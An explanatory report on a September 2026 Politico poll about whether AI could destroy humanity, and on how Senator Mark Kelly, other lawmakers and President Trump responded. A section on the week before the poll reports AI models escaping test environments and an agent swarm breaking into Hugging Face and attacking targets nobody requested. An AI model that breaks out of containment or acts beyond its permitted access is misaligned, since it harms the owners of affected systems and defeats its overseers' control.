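# Washington reactions to Politico's September 2026 poll on AI destroying humanity

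## What did the poll find, and what had happened just before it?

In September 2026 the US news outlet Politico published an opinion poll on whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. In the poll, 63% of the American adults surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that it could. People who study this danger call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of civilisation. News outlets and commentators cited the figure alongside politicians' statements about AI, including a call by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, for Congress to act.

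Public First, a London polling firm, carried out the poll for Politico. The details here come from other outlets' reports, mainly *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), from Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), from the technology site Futurism.

### Design and results

Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, and Politico published the results on Wednesday 16 September. Anadolu reports a margin of error of plus or minus 2.2 percentage points, with wider margins for smaller groups within the sample. By convention, random sampling alone would move a result by no more than the margin of error 19 times out of 20. For the 63% figure, that gives a range of roughly 61% to 65%.

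The published margin of 2.2 points matches the standard formula for a simple random sample. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gives some answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half. At that value, with *n* = 2,064, it comes to 2.16 points. The published margin therefore treats the respondents as if Public First had drawn them at random from all US adults. Online pollsters usually invite people from panels of volunteers instead, then weight the answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Neither Anadolu nor Landymore describes how Public First recruited its respondents or weighted their answers. The margin does not include error from differences between panel members and other adults that the weights miss, or from the wording of a question.

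According to Anadolu, 17% of respondents called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, which adds up to 63%. Anadolu and Landymore both round the total up to about two-thirds without giving the exact number. The progressive US news site Common Dreams confirms the total in its headline from the day of publication, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

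Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from Sputnik's Chinese-language service, reports that 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none, and the remaining respondents could not answer. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and not an ideal source on American public opinion, but its numbers are consistent with the other two accounts. The 15% and 7% add up to Landymore's 22%, and the 46% that Sputnik gives for "significant" and "moderate" together equals Anadolu's 20% plus 26%.

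| Answer | Share of adults | This answer or a stronger one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 37% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 63% |
| Small risk | 15% | 78% |
| No risk | 7% | |
| Could not answer | 15% | |

The headline number depends heavily on which answers a writer counts, as the right-hand column shows. Sputnik included "small" and reported that 78% saw some risk. Counting only the two strongest answers gives 37%. "Moderate" was the most common single answer, and the 63% figure is a majority only because it includes those respondents. But the 63% is a share of all respondents, including those who could not answer. Among those who did answer, the share is about 74%.

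The partisan split was modest, with 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in the 2024 presidential election, and 60% of Donald Trump's voters seeing at least a moderate risk. Anadolu reports that the concern also ran across gender and age groups.

Neither account gives the number of Harris and Trump voters in the sample. If there were about 650 of each, which is plausible for a sample of this size, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about five points, so the ten-point gap is probably real. It is still small compared with what the two groups share, since a clear majority of each gave one of the top three answers. Landymore also notes that the "almost certain" group divided evenly between Harris and Trump voters. The two groups therefore seem to differ in the middle of the scale, among people who chose "significant" or "moderate".

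### Perceived risk, expectation and worry

The question asked how large respondents thought the risk was, not whether they expected AI to wipe out humanity or how much the prospect worried them. People often answer these three questions quite differently. Most homeowners who buy fire insurance see a risk of fire without expecting one or worrying much about it. Similarly, a respondent who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten could reasonably call that a moderate or even significant risk while expecting humanity to survive.

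Polls that ask what people expect or worry about get different results. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, while the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The samples and wordings differ too much for a strict comparison, but the spread suggests that the verb in the question strongly affects the result.

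In the Public First poll, the "almost certain" answer comes closest to showing that people expect AI to destroy humanity, but even that answer is ambiguous. Some of the 17% who chose it may have meant only that AI *could* destroy humanity, while others may have meant that it *will*. The poll can't distinguish between them, so I would not read even the 17% as a count of people who think humanity is doomed.

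The other answers are imprecise in a different way, because Public First had respondents choose between words, not probabilities. One person's "moderate" may be a 2% chance and another's 40%. The accounts also mention no deadline. Anadolu refers to AI "eventually" destroying humanity, so a respondent worried about 2030 and one worried about a few centuries from now could have given the same answer.

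Common Dreams wrote in its headline that Americans "fear" AI could end humanity, and Futurism wrote in its own that most of them are "terrified". But the poll's risk question didn't measure fear. Some respondents surely were afraid, though a person can see a moderate risk and stay calm.

### The week before the poll

Public First began polling at the end of an unusual week for the AI industry, centred on OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. The companies compete to build the most capable AI models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

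That summer, about a week apart, both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Each company paused some of its testing while it added monitoring and safeguards.

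On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

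The Associated Press wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Coxon for the news site Axios, put the resignation post at over 115 million views by the Wednesday evening. One user can view a post several times, and X has users all over the world, so we cannot tell from these figures how many of the 2,064 Americans in the poll had seen Coxon's warning. A fair number had probably at least heard of it.

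Coxon's case was somewhat narrower in the interview than in the posts. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about where the pressure to race would lead, because a company under that pressure has "to cut corners". He had been there for only four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He offered this as a sign that he had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. He still held shares in OpenAI, however.

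People inside Anthropic backed Coxon, which made him harder to dismiss as a departing employee with four months' service. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger, who was staying at the company, leads its alignment science, the research on making AI systems do what their developers intend.

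On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with worse to come if capabilities grew without stronger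 safeguards.

That forecast is of severe economic damage, which is grave but less extreme than the destruction of humanity that Public First asked about.

Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
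2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support, because certain forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

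Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. His proposal was therefore milder than the pause Public First described to respondents in another question, which would have halted the development of more advanced AI.

Two of Amodei's main competitors, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and xAI owner Elon Musk, agreed with him the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said he would commit to similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which drew on AFP and Reuters reports.

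The call had precedents. Anthropic had urged developers in early June to slow or suspend their work, and Altman had said in late July that they might need to ease off voluntarily to let society catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development. In September, for the first time, the heads of three rival companies said much the same thing on the same day, to the very large audience Coxon had just drawn.

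Public First began collecting answers the next morning, 13 September, the same day President Trump dismissed the fears as things that "won't happen". The questionnaire partly reflected that week's argument. Coxon had insisted that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and Public First asked respondents whether AI leaders who give such warnings believe them or are promoting their products.

Landymore ties the result to these events, and they probably had some effect. But neither Landymore nor Anadolu cites an earlier poll with the same question, and without one nobody can say what the 63% figure would have been two weeks before. Between 29 May and 3 June, more than three months before Coxon resigned, 27% of voters told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely, so at least some of the alarm predated the resignation.

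## What did Senator Mark Kelly call for, and how did ABC15 use the figure?

The link between Kelly and the 63% figure comes from an interview with ABC15, a Phoenix television station. Repeated web and news searches did not find the station's report, so its date, Kelly's exact words and how the figure came up are unconfirmed.

It would be a mistake to credit Kelly with citing the poll until ABC15's report is available, because it is unclear how the figure came up. Kelly may have quoted it himself to argue for action. The interviewer may have raised it, in which case Kelly was at most responding to it. Or it may have appeared only in the written story, where the station placed it beside Kelly's statement even though he may never have mentioned it.

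Kelly announced a bill in a Senate speech on 22 September 2026, six days after Politico published the poll, and introduced it on 24 September. Its central idea came from a policy plan he had released a year earlier.

### The floor speech

Kelly flew the space shuttle before entering politics, and he built the speech around that experience. Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech* (2026), a post on an openly liberal site, quotes it at length. On a shuttle, Kelly said, there is "always a catastrophic failure lurking around every corner", so the crew watches the data, ignores the noise and listens for alarms. With AI, he said, the alarm came from people inside the industry, who were discussing "catastrophic damage" and the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade".

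Kelly presented those last words as a quotation, and they closely match Jacob Coxon's resignation post from two weeks earlier. Coxon had written that AI "could" kill us all. Kelly used "will" instead, but he wasn't predicting that it would happen, because he referred only to "the chance that" it will.

He then accused President Trump and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, of ignoring the alarm. Kelly said that Trump had called Americans' fears a "hoax" and denied that the country needed new guardrails, and that Johnson had said Congress was not qualified to make them. Kelly also attacked a "seven-week recess". McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, for the public broadcaster NPR, that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November midterm elections. The Senate, where Kelly serves, was still in session.

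The polling number Kelly cited in the speech was 80%, which he gave as the share of Americans who agreed on something they wanted from Congress. The 63% figure measures how much risk people see, so it cannot be the same result.

After describing the emergency, Kelly said that a leader's response should be "You act," and called for the Make AI Work for Americans Act. He appealed to colleagues by saying, "No one else is coming to the rescue," according to O'Sullivan (2026) in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*, a report for the Phoenix radio station KTAR.

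### How the bill would work

The most detailed account of the bill is Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The bill would create a federal fund, the AI Horizon Fund, and finance it with three new taxes on the largest technology companies:

- a tax on revenue from digital advertising
- a tax on the use of AI, based on the data that AI systems generate
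- a tax on AI companies' "excess profits"

Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, would owe the first of these taxes even if their AI products lost money. A company that sells AI at a loss could still owe the usage tax, but the excess-profits tax would raise little until AI companies made large profits.

Roll Call does not give the tax rates or the thresholds for which companies count as the largest and which profits count as excess. Kelly's office did not immediately respond when Roll Call asked how much the taxes might raise each year. Without those numbers, nobody can judge whether the fund could afford what it is meant to pay for.

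Congress would start the fund with $30 billion so that the fund would not have to wait for the taxes to come in, and it would repay the Treasury over time. Taxpayers would in effect be lending the money and would presumably bear the loss if the taxes fell short.

A council of AI experts, including some from labour, higher education and workforce development, would oversee the fund. Roll Call lists three main uses for the money: support for entrepreneurs and small businesses, higher unemployment benefits, and grants for paid service jobs that lead into careers relying on "human judgment, trust, physical presence" and similar qualities. The unemployment benefits would replace at least 75% of a worker's wages for 26 weeks.

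For someone who had earned $1,000 a week, that would be at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the full period. If the fund paid the whole benefit, the initial $30 billion would cover about 1.5 million such workers and leave nothing for the other programmes. Existing unemployment insurance would probably pay part of it. But Kelly's plan cites an estimate of 12 million job transitions by 2030, so what the taxes raise in the long run matters much more than the initial sum.

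*Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), which Kelly's office published on the day he introduced the bill, includes endorsements that suggest whom supporters expect to benefit. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, points to entry-level workers, who could gain experience through more national service jobs. Michael Crow, president of Arizona State University, mentions AI literacy, postsecondary education and mid-career workers. A local branch of the Teamsters union welcomes the money for apprenticeships, and Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community, welcomes the opportunities for tribal workers. Universities and unions would probably run some of the training, so some of this support comes from organisations with a stake in the spending.

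Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, calls safety and innovation "two sides of the same coin", but her case for the bill is also about workers.

### What Kelly had proposed a year earlier

Kelly released the plan behind the bill, *AI for America*, on 17 September 2025, almost exactly a year before the Politico poll. It already contained the AI Horizon Fund, the training programmes and more generous unemployment insurance. The poll therefore can't have inspired the main idea, though it may have affected the tone or timing of Kelly's appeal.

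The fund in Kelly's bill differs somewhat from the one in the roadmap. The roadmap offered several ways for AI companies to pay, including charges based on their use of power, water and land, but Roll Call lists no such charge among the bill's taxes. The roadmap would also have spent part of the fund on energy and water infrastructure. O'Sullivan still described that as one of the fund's purposes the day before Kelly introduced the bill. Roll Call, which quoted the bill's text the day after its introduction, treats energy as part of Kelly's broader plan and is probably the better guide to what the bill contains.

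Safety is a small part of the roadmap. Of its 16 numbered recommendations, two are about setting up the fund, six are about workers and eight are about infrastructure. The chapter on public trust has none, but it says that developers must test new models rigorously before release. It also suggests requiring "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave or cause harm. Government agencies could do this with money from the fund, drawing on the national laboratories' experience with sensitive work.

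That chapter mostly names familiar dangers, such as fraud and harm to teenagers' mental health. It ends with six open questions, including how governments should guard against "significant AI-related incidents or emerging threats". This is the closest the roadmap comes to existential risk, and it never mentions human extinction or loss of control over AI. It argues for safety partly on commercial grounds, saying that only 41% of Americans were willing to trust AI and that adoption would slow if trust fell further.

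### Fear of extinction and a bill about jobs

Kelly's September speech to the Senate therefore combined a new warning, that AI might kill everyone, with a year-old remedy. He asked senators to pass a bill that would retrain people and support them if they lost their jobs. The programmes that Roll Call describes all concern employment, and none would make an AI system less dangerous. The bill's stated purposes include "mitigating harms" from the adoption of AI, which could be read generously to cover safety research.

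Kelly linked the two fears in one sentence of his speech, saying that Arizonans "wake up wondering" whether today is the day their job disappears, and whether their children will have careers "or have a future at all". The bill addresses only the worry about careers.

Some of Kelly's other proposals are more closely related to catastrophic risk. With Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, he introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which is meant to help the National Security Agency protect American AI from foreign adversaries (*Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*). He also introduced two military bills, one of them intended to keep humans in command of decisions to use force (*Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*). Another bill, introduced with Young and Jim Banks, also an Indiana Republican, would improve federal data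 on how AI affects work (*Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI's Impact*).

| Kelly's proposal | Main purpose | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Support workers, share AI companies' gains | None directly |
| AI DATA Act | Better labour-market data | None |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Protect soldiers' skills as AI spreads | Slight |
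| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Protect advanced AI from foreign adversaries | Indirect, by making theft harder |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Human judgement over autonomous weapons | Partial, for military AI |
| Testing before release (roadmap) | Find potential misuse and other harms | The most direct |

Outside the roadmap, Kelly also supported government testing of AI models, though the bill he announced with the warning was not about testing. In 2026 he criticised Trump for walking away from an executive order that would reportedly have set up a voluntary process for agencies to evaluate some of the most advanced models (*READ: Kelly Posts Piece on Trump Folding to Big Tech on AI*).

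Even if Congress required it, a test at the point of release would come too late to prevent accidents like that summer's escapes from test environments. Dario Amodei's proposals for continuous outside evaluation and limits on the rate of progress address those accidents more directly. Kelly's roadmap has no comparable limits on progress and aims for "long-term AI-dominance".

In Kelly's defence, a senator can pursue different problems through different bills, and job losses may well be the likelier harm. But they are not the harm most people reported fearing. Roll Call cites an August Gallup survey in which 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their job obsolete, less than half the 63% figure in the Politico poll. The questions differ a great deal, and it is easier to call a risk moderate than to say you are worried about your own job. Still, a politician who wanted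 to address the fear in the Politico poll would have started with a different bill.

### Kelly's reasons, and an objection

Kelly argues for the taxes mainly on grounds of fairness. He said in the speech that AI companies are "getting rich" from a technology that learned from what humanity had discovered and written, and should return some of the money. He added that we can't expect corporations to help "out of the goodness of their hearts". The roadmap also argues that the taxes are in the companies' own interest, because they need skilled workers, reliable power and public goodwill, and could lose all of these if ordinary people bore the costs of AI. It describes Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, as underfunded and says it too often failed them.

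Kelly has been fairly consistent about this. In January 2026 he told Axios that most people were more worried about things like the cost of living than about what AI might one day offer them, and that "we want AI to be successful" (*Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026)). In March, at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he presented the roadmap as a starting point for regulation and called for a "worker-centric" approach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026). Both times he spoke mainly about the economy. The politics may have changed by September, since Roll Call describes Democrats as looking for a clear position on AI before the midterms and Kelly as a possible presidential candidate in 2028.

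The Arizona columnist Robert Robb criticized the roadmap's version of the fund in *Mark Kelly's government-heavy approach to AI*. He argued that AI developers would reinvest any profits in their products for a long time, so a tax would take money they need to compete with China. That would defeat one of Kelly's own aims. Robb also complained that Kelly had not said who would decide how to spend the money.

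The bill provides for a council, which partly addresses the complaint about control. The argument about investment is harder to dismiss, and I think it applies most strongly to the usage tax, which a company could owe before it made any profit. The damage would depend on the tax rate. But someone who shares Coxon's fears might consider slower investment in AI the best thing about the bill. Kelly can't easily make that argument, because he has promised that the United States will stay ahead.

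The bill had no co-sponsors on 25 September. Three days later, as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all': Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the elections, a weak one on consumers' electricity costs.

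## Did other members of Congress or the White House respond to the figure?

No other member of Congress, and no one at the White House, is known to have cited the 63% figure directly, though someone may have done so in a newsletter or speech that reporters didn't cover. Most of the politicians who spoke about AI that September gave other reasons for their positions, chiefly the warnings from inside the industry. Many had spoken before Politico published the poll on Wednesday 16 September, so they could not have been reacting to it.

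| Date (2026) | Politician | Statement or proposal | Link to the 63% figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 September | Donald Trump | Called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax | Before publication |
| 15 September | Mike Johnson | Opposed a moratorium because of China | Before publication |
| 15 September | John Thune | Open to guardrails against the most serious threats | Before publication |
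| 15 September | Josh Hawley | Pressed for a vote on federal testing of advanced AI | Before publication |
| 15 September | Mark Warner | Argued for more AI safety without losing to China | Before publication |
| Reported 16 September | Chris Van Hollen | Mandatory safeguards and testing | Outlet framing |
| Reported 18 September | Ruben Gallego | A Senate select committee on AI | No known link |
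| Reported 18 September | Kevin Cramer | Called Trump's position the least popular in America | No known link |
| 23 September | Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligence | No known link |
| 29 September | Donald Trump | A voluntary accord with AI companies | No known link |
| Early November | Donald Trump | Accepted guardrails, with a condition about China | No known link |

### Van Hollen, Gallego and Sanders

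Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, came closest to responding to the poll. Common Dreams put the 63% figure in its headline on 16 September and summarised the article with a quotation from Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place". He said this should include mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". He does not mention a poll in the quotation, so Common Dreams appears to have made the connection itself, unless a fuller record of his remarks shows otherwise.

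The timing also makes it unlikely that Van Hollen was reacting to the figure. Common Dreams posted the article at 7:54 a.m. Washington time on the day the poll came out, so he would have had to see the results and comment on them before then. Common Dreams more probably already had his statement and combined it with the new poll.

Van Hollen was still making much the same demand two months later. By then Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, and he was challenging Chuck Schumer for Senate Majority Leader. Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, reported for Newsweek on 23 November that he wanted to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks their products create. Liability would probably do more to prevent ordinary harms than extinction, because nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone. Independent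 evaluation might find the danger before such a catastrophe happens.

Giella cites recent cyber disruptions and fears of AI-assisted hacking as the reasons for the plan. Van Hollen did appeal to the public in general terms, saying that the American people should decide how companies develop AI, instead of "a small handful of tech leaders". His argument is about who should have power and doesn't depend on poll results.

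Ruben Gallego, the other Democratic senator from Arizona, criticised Trump more directly. Blog for Arizona's *Gallego Warns AI Could Become ‘Monster on the Loose’* (2026) quoted him on 18 September accusing Trump of dismissing the need for meaningful guardrails. Gallego said that the internet had no autonomy when people switched it on and that a nuclear weapon could not decide to drop itself, but that with AI, "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is on the loose."

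That post appeared two days after the poll and might have been a reaction to it, but Gallego's evidence was Jacob Coxon's resignation and a comment from Evan Hubinger, who had backed Coxon. Hubinger said the industry believed there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. His figure is a probability, unlike the 63% figure, which is a share of the public.

The Frankenstein line may also be older than the poll. On 14 September, the technology site TechRadar ran an almost identical line as a headline, *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026). If that line also came from Gallego, he was making the argument while Public First was still collecting answers.

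Gallego proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI, a special panel for that one subject, to bring together "experts, skeptics, regulators, and government". A committee would not restrain any company by itself, and someone who expected catastrophe within a few years might consider it a slow start. But Congress had no agreed plan to vote on, and responsibility for AI was divided among several existing committees.

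Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately pitched a similar House committee before the poll came out, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, Axios, 15 September 2026). The idea was still under discussion after the election. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Van Hollen's plan called for a joint committee, with members from both chambers.

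Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, went furthest with a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* for Scripps News. Of the proposals in the table, his addresses the fear of extinction most directly, since it targets the kind of system Coxon had warned about. It would also be the hardest to enforce, because there is no agreed test for when an AI system exceeds humans at nearly everything, and the new department would need to apply one before anybody finished building such a system.

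Sanders introduced the bill a week after the poll, but Common Dreams had already reported on a superintelligence bill from him and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, around the time of Coxon's resignation. It also reported on a different poll, in which 72% of Democrats, 70% of independent and third-party voters and 63% of Republicans supported the bill. Overall, 25% of voters opposed it.

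The second 63% is a coincidence, and a "63%" near Sanders's name could come from either poll, so the source is worth checking. The earlier poll does show that polling was part of the public argument for the Sanders bill, but its results came out a week before Politico's.

### Democrats who spoke before the poll

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, discussed AI with Geoff Bennett of PBS in an interview that PBS News posted as *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). According to the full title, he said the country could do this without losing the race to China. The interview was posted at 6:40 p.m. Washington time on 15 September, the evening before Politico published, so anything he said about public concern can't have been a reaction to the 63% figure.

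Other Democrats had voiced alarm even earlier. On 14 September a CNN host asked Chris Coons, a Delaware senator, whether the country had sleepwalked into a crisis, and he answered that it was running towards one, according to Raw Story's *'Cannot afford to miss this moment'* (2026). On 11 September an unnamed House Democrat told Axios, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Solender's report for Axios, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), attributed the alarm to the warnings from Anthropic insiders.

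### Republicans and the race with China

Republican leaders spent much of the same week arguing that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". At a press conference two days later, he said that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said companies could regulate themselves and slow down if they wanted to, but "we cannot have a moratorium", because the country would lose its "edge to China". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) has the fullest account of that day.

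Johnson's point about China is strongest against a moratorium, or against a ban like the one Sanders proposed. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies didn't, the United States would bear the cost of stopping and the dangerous systems might appear anyway. But most of the bills that members of Congress were promoting that week would not have stopped development. Three of them had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor each:

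- Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates.
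- Representatives Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Lieu wanted to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

Testing and publication would take companies some time and money, but would help a competitor much less than a halt would. Mandatory shutdowns could cost more, depending on how often the department used the power.

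Hawley and Blumenthal also disagreed with Johnson about self-regulation. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." As evidence, they said swarms of AI agents had broken into public websites and systems, removing any lingering doubt about the damage such agents could do. Solender reported this the day before the poll appeared.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, took a position between Johnson's and Hawley's. He told reporters on 15 September that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead, according to Deseret News' *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Warner told PBS something similar that evening. Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but he wasn't sure it would get "any traction".

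John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, told reporters that he did not see a solution that would get a vote. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so Republicans could not have passed a bill alone even if they had agreed on one. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that day, despite the public alarm.

The clearest Republican disagreement with Trump came out after the poll. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (18 September 2026) reported that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." John Kennedy of Louisiana raised "The Terminator risk", the possibility that AI systems might become something like an independent species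 and stop working for people. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who usually stayed close to Trump, also rejected the word "hoax".

Some of these remarks may predate the poll. In the same article, Johnson defends Trump and says "We're 49 days out from an election". The midterms were on 3 November, so Johnson was speaking on 15 September, the day before publication. Raw Story does not date the other remarks, and its account of the MS NOW report does not mention the Politico poll.

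Johnson defended Trump by saying he had only denied that everyone would be dead in ten years. This is a generous reading, because Trump's post applied the word to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". Read literally, that also covers the hacking incidents that worried Hawley and Blumenthal.

Republicans who rejected Trump's description and took the risk seriously did not agree on what Congress should do. Tillis, who was retiring, wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" and work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could put some of the results into law. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York wanted Congress to play a larger role.

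Others distrusted the people giving the warnings. On 18 September, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) described growing Republican scepticism about why AI leaders were asking for regulation. On 23 September, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. It said they trusted the technology but strongly distrusted the largest companies making it. Raw Story leans left and has little sympathy for Republicans, but Prior's article suggests much the same suspicion.

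Trump was suspicious for a different reason. In his 14 September post, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with the money-grab argument, since the companies wouldn't make money from rules that bankrupted them. The two arguments could both hold if the companies expected weak rules, or rules that would hurt smaller competitors more, but that would be as much a reason to write better rules as to write none.

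### Trump, from "hoax" to an accord

Trump wrote the "hoax" post on Monday 14 September, the second of the three days on which Public First collected answers, so he cannot have been responding to the results. His post may have affected them, since some respondents may have read it before answering. It could have reassured some of his supporters and alarmed some of his opponents, but neither effect can be measured without a breakdown of the answers by day.

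Trump also used the China argument, writing that President Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. He predicted that AI and data centres would become a bigger engine of economic development than oil, gold or the internet. In another post that day he said the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The claim about existing powers is the more serious one, but laws such as those against hacking and fraud mostly apply after the harm, while the bills in Congress were meant to find dangerous behaviour beforehand.

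The White House was arranging a meeting with AI leaders before the poll came out. Johnson said on 15 September that he and Trump "are summoning" them, possibly within the next week. Trump met technology executives on 29 September, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day.

The accord's name is confusing. According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of any kind. The accord is therefore not specifically about the far more capable systems that Sanders had proposed to ban six days earlier.

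Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement went further than the "hoax" post would have led readers to expect, but it did not require Trump to accept new legislation, and it was compatible with Johnson's view that companies should police themselves.

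In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This was a real change from the post saying that a clever president was the only guardrail AI needed, and it put him fairly close to Thune's September position. But on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He may have meant that light or voluntary guardrails were acceptable but strict, binding ones were not.

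### Is there evidence that polling influenced them?

The accord came 13 days after the poll, and Trump's remark about guardrails came several weeks later. This timing is consistent with public opinion having pushed him, but also with his never having heard of the poll. An aide's account of why the White House acted, or a remark from Trump connecting his position with voters' fears, would help show which explanation is right, but neither has turned up.

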